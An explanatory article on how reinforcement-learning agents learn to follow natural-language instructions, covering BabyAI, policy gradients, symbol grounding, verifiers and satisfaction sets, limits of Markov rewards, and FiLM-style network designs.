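# Grounding natural-language instructions in reinforcement learning: how agents learn to satisfy goal specifications

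## Background: agents, rewards and instructions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. If the agent also receives a sentence describing a goal, and is rewarded for achieving that goal, it can learn to follow instructions without being told what any word means. Most of this research uses small simulated worlds and artificial or simplified English.

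*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) describes one such world, a grid of rooms for measuring how much training an agent needs before it can follow instructions. Suppose the agent is told to "open the red door". The door is locked and the red key is in another room, but the instruction does not mention a key. The paper calls an instruction paired with a starting arrangement of the world a mission.

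At each step the agent gets the text of the instruction and a view of the seven-by-seven block of tiles in front of it. Walls and closed doors block the view. Each tile is encoded as three integers, for the type of object on it, the object's colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent then picks one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door directly ahead) and "done". To succeed, it has to wander until it sees the red key, walk up to it, pick it up, find the red door, face it and toggle.

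The agent gets a single reward for all of this, when the door opens. Picking up the key earns nothing. The reward is $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{max}$, where $n$ is the number of steps the agent took and $n_{max}$ is the step limit for that mission. If the agent runs out of steps first, it receives zero. A reward that comes only when the whole task is complete is called a sparse reward, and it gives the agent very little feedback. Even BabyAI's scripted teacher, which knows the rules of the game, needs about 82 actions on average for missions with locked doors like this one.

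### States, policies and returns

The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the red-door mission it includes the contents of every tile in every room, the agent's position and heading, and whatever the agent is carrying.

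The agent observes only the forty-nine tiles ahead of it, never the full state, so the problem is partially observable. The agent may pass the red door long before it finds the key, and by then the door is out of view. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues therefore gave their agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it assigns a probability to every available action $a$. Agents that follow instructions need an instruction-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid x, c)$, which depends on the instruction $c$ as well as the observation $x$. The agent may need to turn left for "open the red door" and right for "open the blue door", even when it is standing in the same spot with the same view.

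What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one, 0.99 in the BabyAI experiments. Both the discount and the reward formula favour faster solutions. Suppose the limit is 400 steps and the agent opens the door on step 80. The reward is 0.82, but discounting it over 79 steps reduces the return from the starting position to about 0.37. An agent that needed 40 steps would have a return of about 0.61.

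### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Policy-gradient methods improve it by making the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, used the method to train a program on written instructions, and in the notation above their central equation is

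$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, $\tau$ is a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The left side is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise the average return. On the right, each term of the sum is the change to $\theta$ that would make the action taken at step $t$ more probable in that situation, and the return multiplies the whole sum. After a successful attempt, every action in it becomes a little more likely and the alternatives a little less likely. In this basic version, an attempt with a return of zero changes nothing. Later refinements compare the return with what the agent could have expected, so that a lower return than expected makes the actions in that attempt less likely.

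Nobody can compute the average over all possible trajectories. The algorithm lets the agent act and uses the trajectories that result, and Branavan and colleagues found that one per update is often enough. The equation also has no term for how the world responds to actions. Those probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish when one takes the gradient, and the agent can learn to use keys without anyone writing down what keys do. (A classical planner starts from exactly such a written account, in terms of predicates like "holding(key)".)

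The method gives equal credit to every action in a successful attempt. If the agent took a wrong turn and picked up a ball on its way to the red door, those actions get as much credit as picking up the key. These accidents average out only over many attempts, because toggling the red door is part of every success and picking up the ball is part of few. The method is also not guaranteed to find the best policy, since it can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

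Imitation learning avoids the search for a first success. The learner receives demonstrations, which are recorded successful attempts by a person or a program. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, it raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did at each step. The update is the sum in the equation above, without the return and with the demonstrator's trajectory in place of the agent's. Every step of the recording provides information, whereas the red-door mission yields one number after eighty steps. On the BabyAI levels where Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues compared the two methods, reinforcement learning needed between two and ten times as many attempts as imitation learning needed demonstrations. However, the demonstrator must already be able to do the task and must do it many times. A learner trained only on competent demonstrations may also have no example of how to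 recover from a mistake.

Imitating demonstrations can be treated as a special case of learning from rewards. Branavan and colleagues consider a reward that equals one when the agent reproduces an annotated action sequence exactly and zero otherwise. With deterministic transitions, the expected reward is the probability that the policy produces that sequence, so increasing it is maximum-likelihood imitation. Under this reward, only the demonstrated trajectory is correct, whereas the reward for opening the red door can be earned by any trajectory that ends with the door open, including routes that no demonstrator would have taken.

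### Grounding

The agent receives the word "red" as an arbitrary token. If BabyAI used "blick" instead of "red" throughout, a network starting from random weights would face exactly the same problem. Grounding means connecting words to the things, properties and actions they refer to in the agent's world. The term comes from a problem that Harnad (1990) posed in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*.

Harnad criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system, in which thinking consists of manipulating tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An observer can interpret such a system as being about horses or doors, but Harnad argued that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", just as the meaning of a printed book is. He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters,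 so looking them up never reveals what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on knowledge of the world, as code-breakers do with dead scripts. Harnad thought it was impossible to learn a first language this way.

Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that one only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that making this connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and that treating it as a matter of fitting a camera to a symbol system underrates it. Harnad's proposed solution works from the bottom up. Sensory copies of objects allow a system to tell one horse from another. Feature detectors, most of them learned, then pick out what horses have in common and what separates them from mules. The word "horse" becomes the name of that category, and more complex symbols build on such names. Harnad proposed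 neural networks as a natural way to learn the detectors. This separates the problem from John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules and understands nothing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covered neural networks, while Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and hoped the problem could be solved.

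By Harnad's standard, the BabyAI agent's task is easy. Its observations already encode "door" and "red" as separate integers, so most of the sorting of raw sensation into categories is done before learning begins. The agent still has to learn which word goes with which integer and how to act on the instruction. Research on instruction following generally uses "grounding" in this more modest sense; Luketina and colleagues define it as learning the correspondence between language and features of the environment. An agent's skill at this doesn't settle whether its words mean anything to it in Harnad's sense.

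### Language as the task and language as an aid

Some sentences that an agent receives are not instructions. Luketina and colleagues distinguish language-conditional reinforcement learning, where language is part of the problem itself, from language-assisted reinforcement learning, where language only makes the problem easier to learn. One of their examples of assistance, a note saying that a key opens a door of the same colour, would fit the red-door mission. The agent could discover this without the note by trying keys, but without the instruction "open the red door", nothing would determine which door it should open.

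When language states the task, the reward depends on the sentence, so the same final state can earn a reward under one instruction and nothing under another. The reward function is the same with or without language that only helps the agent. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) still uses this distinction and studies the second case in a game called Read to Fight Monsters. Its agent has a set of written tips and repeatedly selects the one that best suits its current situation. The paper confusingly calls these tips "instructions", although the reward in its formal set-up depends only on states and actions.

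The boundary between instructions that define a task and text that helps an agent complete it is not always sharp. Luketina and colleagues note that a system can use both, and that step-by-step instructions may do little more than break up a task that the reward already defines.

### Earlier systems and what people had to supply

Programs could carry out English commands long before agents learned to do so. SHRDLU, which Winograd (1971) described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, controlled a simulated robot hand above a table of toy blocks. It could carry out a typed request to pick up a block bigger than the one it was holding, and then answer questions about why it had moved something. Winograd supplied nearly everything the program used, including the grammar, definitions for about 200 words, and the procedures for reasoning about blocks and moving them.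 Users could add some information in English, such as that they liked blocks that were not red, and the program would use it in later reasoning.

Later systems learned part of this using semantic parsers, which translate sentences into a formal language that a machine can execute. The system in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations* (Chen and Mooney, 2011) learned from examples of people following directions through virtual corridors. It learned to translate "turn to face the sofa" into a command to turn and a check that a sofa is in front. In *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013) found that a person's final position was nearly as informative for training as the whole route. In both cases, though, people had designed the formal language and written the program that executed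 it, and Artzi and Zettlemoyer also supplied a small starting lexicon.

Branavan and colleagues had already tried to train a program without annotated action sequences. It read Windows help articles and carried out the steps they described. Checking whether it had fixed the computer problem was too hard to automate, so the reward was a rough proxy. The program received a penalty if any sentence had no word that matched something on the screen, and otherwise a positive score that favoured using more of the words and fewer actions. It got 65% of actions right with this reward alone, 72% when 20 of the 70 training articles were annotated, and 76% when all of them were. They also trained it on a puzzle game with written tutorials. Every puzzle had the same goal, so the text was only an aid. A version that could read the tutorials solved 45% of the puzzles, compared with 34% for one that could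 not. People still had to supply the reward function, the list of commands and the thousands of features the program used to compare words with objects.

Deep neural networks removed the need for hand-made features. From 2017 on, agents learned to follow simple instructions in two- and three-dimensional worlds from observations and occasional rewards. But someone still had to decide when to give the reward. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) observe in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* that this meant writing a full interpreter for the instruction language, a program that could check any permitted sentence against any state of the world.

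## What counts as satisfying an instruction

Writing such an interpreter means deciding, for every sentence, which outcomes count as success. The satisfaction set of an instruction $c$, written $\mathrm{Sat}(c)$, contains every trajectory that counts as carrying it out. A verifier is a program that tests whether a trajectory $\tau$ belongs to that set:

$$V(c,\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau \in \mathrm{Sat}(c)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

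For "open the red door", the set contains every trajectory in which the agent opens the red door, whether it goes straight there or inspects every other room first. The agent never receives a list of these trajectories. It learns only whether its own attempts belong to the set, based on whether it gets a reward. According to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, *BabyAI Environments*, every BabyAI level has a verifier. The verifier reads the simulator's full state, so it can check doors that the agent cannot see.

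Differently worded instructions can have the same satisfaction set, such as "open the blue door, then open the red door" and "open the red door after you open the blue door". An agent may still learn to follow one wording and not the other. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recommends separating the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. One can then ask whether two goals mean the same thing, and whether a given way of writing goals can express a given meaning.

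### Final states and histories

A verifier can check "open the red door" from a single state. It needs some history to check "open the red door after you open the blue door", a type of instruction in the Farama Foundation's *Open Doors Order*, a BabyAI level. Once both doors are open, the state is the same whichever one the agent opened first, so the verifier also has to store whether the blue door was already open when the agent opened the red one.

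Whether an agent has satisfied even "pick up the ball" can depend on what it was holding a moment earlier. Facebook's *modeling long term future*, a research project built on BabyAI, contains an early version of the verifier code. This code counts "pick up" as satisfied if the agent was carrying nothing one step ago and is carrying a matching object now. For "open", it checks only that the agent is facing a matching door and that the door is open. An agent that walked up to a door that was open from the start would pass, though few English speakers would say it had opened the door.

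An agent fails the instruction "never touch the box" as soon as it touches the box, but the verifier can't confirm success until the attempt ends. An agent can also satisfy this instruction by standing still, so prohibitions are more useful when attached to a goal, as in "open the red door without touching the box".

The agent needs memory too. For example, it may be told to "go to the blue key, then go to the red ball". The grid does not show whether the agent has already visited the key. When the agent is halfway between the two objects, it should turn towards the key if it has not been there yet and towards the ball if it has. A policy that depends only on the current state must do the same thing in both cases.

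Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest state and action. When a reward also depends on earlier events, the usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) has a reward that depends on the smallest distance the robot has recorded so far, which becomes Markov once that distance is added to the robot's physical state. The same method works for instructions if the agent can observe the verifier's memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) does this with reward machines, which are verifiers with a finite number of internal states. The BabyAI agent can't observe the verifier's memory, so its recurrent network has to learn what to remember.

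There are a great many things it could remember. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) notes that the number of possible facts about a history grows double-exponentially with its length, so designers usually choose the relevant ones by hand. Instructions make the choice easier, because "after you open the blue door" names the event to keep track of. Some instructions still need more than a few bits. Ordinary reward machines can't express tasks that require counting, according to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025). (With a step limit, the count can't grow forever, but the machine needs a separate internal state for every number it might reach.)

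### Harder cases

Suppose there are three red doors and the instruction is "open a red door". Opening any of them should count, so the satisfaction set is the union of the sets for the individual doors, and the agent can pick the nearest. The early BabyAI code lists every object that matches the description and accepts any of them. It makes this list when it starts checking the instruction, so if the instruction is "pick up the grey box behind you", the same box remains correct after the agent turns to face it.

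Whoever writes the verifier for an instruction containing "and" has to choose how to interpret the word. *EgoTV* (2023) is a benchmark for programs that judge whether a first-person video shows a described task. Its descriptions use "and", "then", "before" and "after" to indicate which steps have a fixed order and which don't. If "open the red door and open the blue door" leaves the order free, its satisfaction set includes both orders. The verifier must also either allow or forbid closing the red door again before opening the blue one. A person would probably expect to find both doors open at the end. But requiring both results to hold at the end can't work for "pick up the key and pick up the ball" in BabyAI, where the agent can carry only one object at a time.

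If each half of an instruction has its own satisfaction set, and it is enough to do each thing at some point, the set for "and" is their intersection. The agent has to plan for the combined goal rather than blend the behaviours for each half. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that can reach a big cheese by way of a small blue cheese or a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To collect all three, it needs a new route.

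The red-door mission also requires a step that the instruction leaves out, fetching the key. The satisfaction set contains the trajectories in which the agent opens the red door, so its definition doesn't need to mention keys. When the door is locked, every achievable trajectory in the set includes picking up the key, but when it is unlocked, the same verifier accepts an agent that ignores the key. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in general this way, as preferences over histories that make no reference to the environment. An instruction can be short because the environment determines which histories are possible.

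"Build an L-like shape" describes a final state, but it is unclear whether some arrangements count, such as a mirror-image L or an L with a spare block nearby. A programmer can decide these cases one by one, though some of the decisions will be arbitrary. Bahdanau and colleagues, working on block arrangements, instead rewarded the agent using a model that had learned from examples.

Whether a football team followed the instruction "play defensively" is a matter of degree, and depends on how often its players did certain things over a whole match. The instruction doesn't describe a final state, and a team can defend well and still lose. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow instructions such as prioritising defence and counterattacking quickly when a chance came. They concluded that such instructions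 often have no clear rule for success, and trained the agents without a verifier.

Sun and colleagues picked ten behaviours and gave each a style parameter, which is either a number between 0 and 1 or an on/off switch. The parameter changes how much reward the agent gets for that behaviour. During training the parameters vary from one match to the next, and the policy receives them as input, so a single policy learns many styles. A separate network, built on a pretrained language model, learns to translate sentences into parameter values. The policy can therefore train without anyone deciding whether a match satisfied a sentence. The meaning of "defensively" still has to be specified, but this happens in the examples that teach the translation network which values go with which sentences.

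### What BabyAI's reward adds to the instruction

Suppose an agent received 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. Its expected return would be its probability of carrying out the instruction:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(c,\tau)] = P(\tau \in \mathrm{Sat}(c))$$

BabyAI's reward for a success also depends on speed. It is $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{max}$, where $n$ is the number of steps taken and $n_{max}$ is the step limit. Every success earns at least 0.1, which is always more than a failure earns. But the agent maximises its average reward over attempts, so it can accept more failures in exchange for faster successes.

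With a limit of 64 steps, success after 10 steps earns 0.859 and success after 60 steps earns 0.156. Suppose the agent can take either a 60-step route that always works or a 10-step shortcut that works 19% of the time and otherwise ends in failure. The shortcut earns $0.19 \times 0.859 \approx 0.163$ on average, which is more than the safe route earns, so an agent maximizing expected reward should take the shortcut and fail about four times out of five. With BabyAI's discount factor of 0.99, the bias is stronger, and the shortcut is the better choice even if it works just over 11% of the time.

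Nothing in "open the red door" implies this preference, and a person who wanted the door open would almost certainly choose the safe route. But there is a reason to reward speed. With a plain reward of 1 and no discounting, an agent that wanders for 60 steps gets the same reward as one that takes 10, so it has no incentive to improve. The 0.9 in the formula is a compromise and could be smaller. If it were 0.1, the safe route would be worth 0.91, and the shortcut would have to work about 92% of the time to match it.

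The formula also leaves out side effects. The agent can leave every other door open, drop the key in a doorway or carry a box to the far side of the maze, and its reward depends only on whether and when the red door opened. All of these trajectories are in the satisfaction set. A designer could subtract a penalty for each kind of side effect, but would have to think of each kind beforehand and decide how much it matters. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier observation that it is hard to quantify how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork.

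Extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a designer gives the agent an extra reward each time it picks up the key. If the reward is large enough, the agent does best by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it until time runs out. Abel and Ho discuss the standard remedy, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The extra reward has to be a difference between the values of two successive states, so that the agent loses by dropping the key what it gained by picking it up. This keeps the best policies the same, but it can't correct an original reward that was wrong, such as one with too large a bonus for speed.

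### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The order-dependent instructions above needed a verifier with memory. Abel and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, this memory can't be replaced by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. They considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward gives the right result. With a set of acceptable policies, the right result means that all of these policies earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

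Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. It is easier to follow with buttons. An agent walks through room A and then room B, and in each room it presses either a red button or a blue one. The instruction is "press a different colour in each room". There are two acceptable policies, red then blue and blue then red. Write $r_A(\text{red})$ for the reward for pressing red in room A, and so on. Then

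$$\underbrace{[r_A(\text{red}) + \gamma r_B(\text{blue})] + [r_A(\text{blue}) + \gamma r_B(\text{red})]}_{\text{the two acceptable policies}} = \underbrace{[r_A(\text{red}) + \gamma r_B(\text{red})] + [r_A(\text{blue}) + \gamma r_B(\text{blue})]}_{\text{the two unacceptable policies}}$$

The two acceptable policies together collect the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't each earn more than either unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task in a grid world, "always move in the same direction", which rewards can't express because the reward for a move can't depend on the previous move.

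A designer who only needs one agent to behave acceptably doesn't need both policies. A reward for pressing red in A and blue in B is Markov, and it produces an agent that follows the instruction. But this reward no longer matches the satisfaction set. Under it, an agent that pressed blue and then red would have made two mistakes, even though it satisfied the instruction.

The more common reply is to add information to the state. If the state in room B includes the colour the agent pressed in room A, "room B after red" and "room B after blue" are different states, and the designer can give a reward of 1 for blue in the first and for red in the second. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and several co-authors showed in 2022 that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the two-state example this way. The theorem applies to a fixed description of the state, and the designer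 of a simulated world can often change that description.

Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the proportion of these rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports when none does.

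Another of their results, which matters more for instructions, is that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. An agent learning to follow "open the red door" gets the same instruction in thousands of different mazes. A designer who chose rewards state by state might have to choose new ones for each maze, whereas a verifier that checks whether the agent opened the red door can apply the same test in all of them.

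Bowling and colleagues gave a more general answer. If someone's preferences over histories meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. One can then always define the reward for the next step $t$ as the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. For a goal like opening a door, with utility 1 once the agent has succeeded and 0 before that, the reward is 1 at the moment of success. But computing the reward may require remembering the entire history.

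To get a Markov reward, the preferences must satisfy a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Adding the same first step to two histories may change the difference between them only by shrinking it by a factor $\gamma$. The button task violates this condition because blue is the better choice in room B if the agent pressed red in room A, but the worse choice if it pressed blue there.

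Some goals can't be expressed as rewards even with a richer state. Bowling and colleagues discuss objectives with a constraint on an average, such as being as fast as possible while keeping average damage below a limit. These objectives can violate the standard rationality conditions. They also don't fit the idea of a satisfaction set, because whether the agent meets the limit depends on all its attempts together rather than on any single trajectory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "Make sure you can always get back to the start." To check this instruction, a verifier needs the rules of the world, because a recording of the agent's movements doesn't show which other movements were possible.

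### Literal and intended meaning

A verifier checks a trajectory against the meaning its programmer gave the instruction, which may differ from what the speaker meant. It can accept trajectories the speaker wouldn't want, such as ones that wreck the room on the way to the door. It can also reject what the speaker did want. If the speaker said "red" by mistake and wanted the blue door, an agent that opened the blue door would get no reward. In both cases, training on the verifier's reward pushes the agent towards satisfying the literal instruction.

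A speaker can narrow the gap by saying what matters as well as what to do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions of what is valuable, using mushroom picking as an example. A guide can tell a beginner to pick a particular mushroom, or can explain that blue mushrooms are bad. In the paper's model, each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, and the listener picks one mushroom from each patch. An instruction names a mushroom, and a literal listener picks it if it is in the patch and otherwise chooses at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

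The better choice depends on how many patches the listener will visit before the speaker can talk to it again. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, $H$, and a speaker who wants the listener to do well maximises

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the listener's expected reward in the patch in front of it and $U_{\text{future}}$ is its expected reward in an average patch. They simulated this for all 84 possible starting patches. With a horizon of one, instructions earned 1.75 on average, the highest possible score. As the horizon grew, descriptions did better, because knowing that blue is bad helps in every patch that contains a blue mushroom.

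In Sumers and colleagues' model, an instruction names an action, whereas "open the red door" names an outcome and leaves the agent some freedom in how to reach it. But their comparison between instructions and descriptions still holds, because "open the red door" is satisfied once the door is open, while "I don't like things left in doorways" would apply to every later mission. Descriptions like this supply some of the information that BabyAI's reward leaves out.

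A listener can also go beyond the literal meaning by asking why the speaker chose those words. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them, since she would otherwise have said so. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that reasons this way about values, by considering which values would have made the speaker's sentence a good thing to say. In an experiment with human speakers, it recovered their values. This listener treats an instruction as evidence about what the speaker wants, whereas a verifier treats it as the definition of success. The listener can draw the wrong conclusion if its model of the speaker is wrong, for instance if it misjudges how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having it infer the speaker's planning horizon and values together.

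When an agent can't work out what the speaker meant, the speaker can correct it. *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics* (Röder, 2026) distinguishes three sources of misunderstanding: ambiguous instructions, mistakes by the speaker, and a lack of shared background knowledge. In BabyAI, an ambiguous instruction might be "open the door" when there are two doors, a mistake might be "red" when the speaker meant blue, and a lack of shared knowledge might be "the door we used earlier" when the agent has no record of earlier missions. In Röder's experiments, the operator responds to a wrong action with a further remark, which the robot must use to reinterpret the original instruction. The instruction and the correction together then define success, so the satisfaction set can change during an attempt.

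It is better to catch mistakes before the robot moves. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a system that translates each instruction into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Given "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", the system lists the toy and the whiteboard as the relevant objects and asks the user to confirm them. It then lists the subgoals in plain English, from approaching the toy to releasing it at the whiteboard, and asks again. The user can spot a wrong object or a wrong order, but neither list would mention a vase that the robot should avoid on the way.

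## How reward connects words to actions

A verifier scores a whole attempt with one number, which doesn't show which words the agent interpreted correctly. The agent can still learn what "red" refers to because, over many attempts, the same behaviour earns a reward after some instructions but not others.

### The objective and its gradient

Each training attempt starts from a mission, with instruction $c$ and starting state $s_0$. The policy acts from there and produces a trajectory $\tau$, which earns a return $R(c,\tau)$. The aim is to maximise the average return over missions and over everything the policy might do in them:

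$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(c,s_0)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c,s_0)}\big[R(c,\tau)\big]$$

Because this is an average, common instructions count for more than rare ones. The gradient is the policy-gradient equation that Branavan and colleagues used, but averaged over missions too. In it, the return $R(c,\tau)$ multiplies $\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t,c)$.

The instruction appears twice in this product. In $R(c,\tau)$ it determines, through the verifier, which trajectories earn a reward. In $\pi_\theta$ it is only an input, a string of tokens that may or may not affect the network's actions. The network learns to use the word "red" only if doing so raises the average return.

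### Two words and two buttons

The smallest possible case has two instructions, "red" and "blue", and two buttons of those colours. The agent presses one button and the attempt ends. It gets a reward of 1 if the colour matches the instruction and 0 otherwise. For each instruction, the policy stores one adjustable score per button, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the two scores into probabilities:

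$$\pi(\text{red}\mid c)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{red}}}}{e^{z_{\text{red}}}+e^{z_{\text{blue}}}}$$

All the logits start at zero, so the agent presses each button half the time.

Take the instruction "red". The gradient of $\log\pi(\text{red}\mid c)$ is $1-0.5=+0.5$ for the red logit and $-0.5$ for the blue one. If the agent presses red, the reward of 1 leaves these numbers as they are. If it presses blue, the reward of 0 wipes out the update. Each happens half the time, so the expected gradient is $+0.25$ for red and $-0.25$ for blue. After one step of size 1 the logits are 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of pressing red is

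$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.62$$

A second step brings it to about 73% and a third to about 80%. The instruction "blue" produces equal changes in the opposite direction. Nobody has told the agent that these words name colours or anything else.

A policy that ignores the words uses the same two logits for both instructions. If the instructions are equally common, attempts at "red" raise the red logit by 0.25 on average and attempts at "blue" lower it by 0.25. These changes cancel, so the agent's average reward stays at 0.5 unless it uses the instruction to choose its action.

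If 90% of the training instructions say "red", the pushes no longer cancel, and the net effect on the red logit is $0.9\times0.25-0.1\times0.25=+0.2$. The policy drifts towards always pressing red, which gives an average reward of 0.9 without using the instruction. Using it could add at most another 0.1, but this is hard to learn once the policy almost always presses red. If the agent presses red 99% of the time whatever the instruction is, only one attempt in a thousand is a rewarded press of the blue button, and the expected gradient for the instruction "blue" has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.01. Robots that learn from lopsided demonstrations can end up ignoring their instructions in much the same way.

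Penalising mistakes isn't enough to prevent this. With a reward of −1 for the wrong button, always pressing red still earns 0.8 on average. A better solution is to arrange training so that no fixed habit earns a high reward. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) sampled objects and instructions at random and, where possible, balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They did this to rule out strategies that score well without using the text.

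An agent can learn the difference between two words from reward only if the words call for different behaviour during training. If the only red object in every training maze is a key, an agent that treats "red" and "key" as synonyms loses no reward in training, but it can fail when later asked for a red ball. In BabyAI's simplest level, the room contains a single object, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues note that an agent can solve it without understanding language.

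### Combining the sentence with the view

Storing separate logits for each instruction works for two words, but BabyAI's grammar allows far more sentences than any agent could train on. A practical policy therefore has to use shared parameters to compute its logits from the sentence and the agent's view. What it learns about "red" in one sentence can then carry over to others.

The network first replaces each word with a vector of adjustable numbers. A recurrent network, usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or a long short-term memory (LSTM), processes these vectors in order and updates its internal state after each one. Its final state, $h$, summarizes the sentence. Hermann and colleagues used an LSTM only for tasks where word order mattered. For the rest they added up the word vectors, which made training faster. The sum is the same for "the red object next to the green object" and "the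 green object next to the red object", so the agent can't use it to determine which object to pick up.

A convolutional network turns the agent's view into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one feature is present at each location. After training, one map might respond to green things and another to pillars.

The simplest way to combine the sentence summary and the visual features is to concatenate them into one long list. The next layer multiplies this list by a matrix, so its output is $W_x x + W_h h$, where $x$ stands for the visual features and $h$ for the sentence summary. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent is looking at, so concatenation amounts to adding a constant, set by the sentence, to each feature, as Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) point out in *FiLM*.

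Gated attention multiplies instead. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, compute one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map and multiply the whole map by it:

$$\tilde F_i = a_i F_i, \qquad a=\sigma(Wh+b)$$

Here $F_i$ is the $i$-th feature map, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. For "go to the green pillar", the network can keep the maps for green things and pillars and scale down the rest.

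Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, both multiplies and adds:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(F_i)=\gamma_i F_i+\beta_i$$

The network computes $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ from the sentence, and neither has a fixed range. A multiplier of zero switches a map off, a large one amplifies it, and a negative one flips its sign. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used two FiLM layers in their BabyAI agent. They describe gated attention as FiLM without the added term, applied only at the output layer.

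A scene with a red door and a blue door shows how multiplying maps differs from adding constants to them. Suppose the "red" map is 1 at the red door and 0 elsewhere, the "blue" map is 1 at the blue door and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer sums the maps to score each location. If the word "red" multiplies the red map by 1 and the blue map by 0, the red door scores 1 and the blue door scores 0. The word "blue" can do the reverse. Adding constants to the maps changes every location's score equally, so the doors stay tied. Adding can still select a door if the network replaces negative numbers with zero before summing, as most do. Subtracting 1 from the blue map then removes the blue door.

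Reinforcement learning has to find these multipliers by trial and error. When the agent happens to reach the red door after being told "red", the update makes the steps that led there more probable, for example by raising the multiplier that "red" produces for the red map. Walking to the blue door after "red" earns no reward, so it doesn't reinforce the multiplier that "red" produces for the blue map.

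Perez and colleagues measured how much each part of FiLM matters on a different task, answering questions about pictures of simple solids. The full method got 97.4% right, multiplication alone 96.9% and addition alone 95.9%. Limiting the multipliers to between 0 and 1, as gated attention does, also lowered accuracy to 95.9%. In a model trained with both parts, replacing the multipliers with their average values lowered accuracy by 65.4 percentage points, while replacing the added terms with theirs lowered it by 1.0. So a network can learn the task with either part alone, but when it has both it relies mostly on multiplication.

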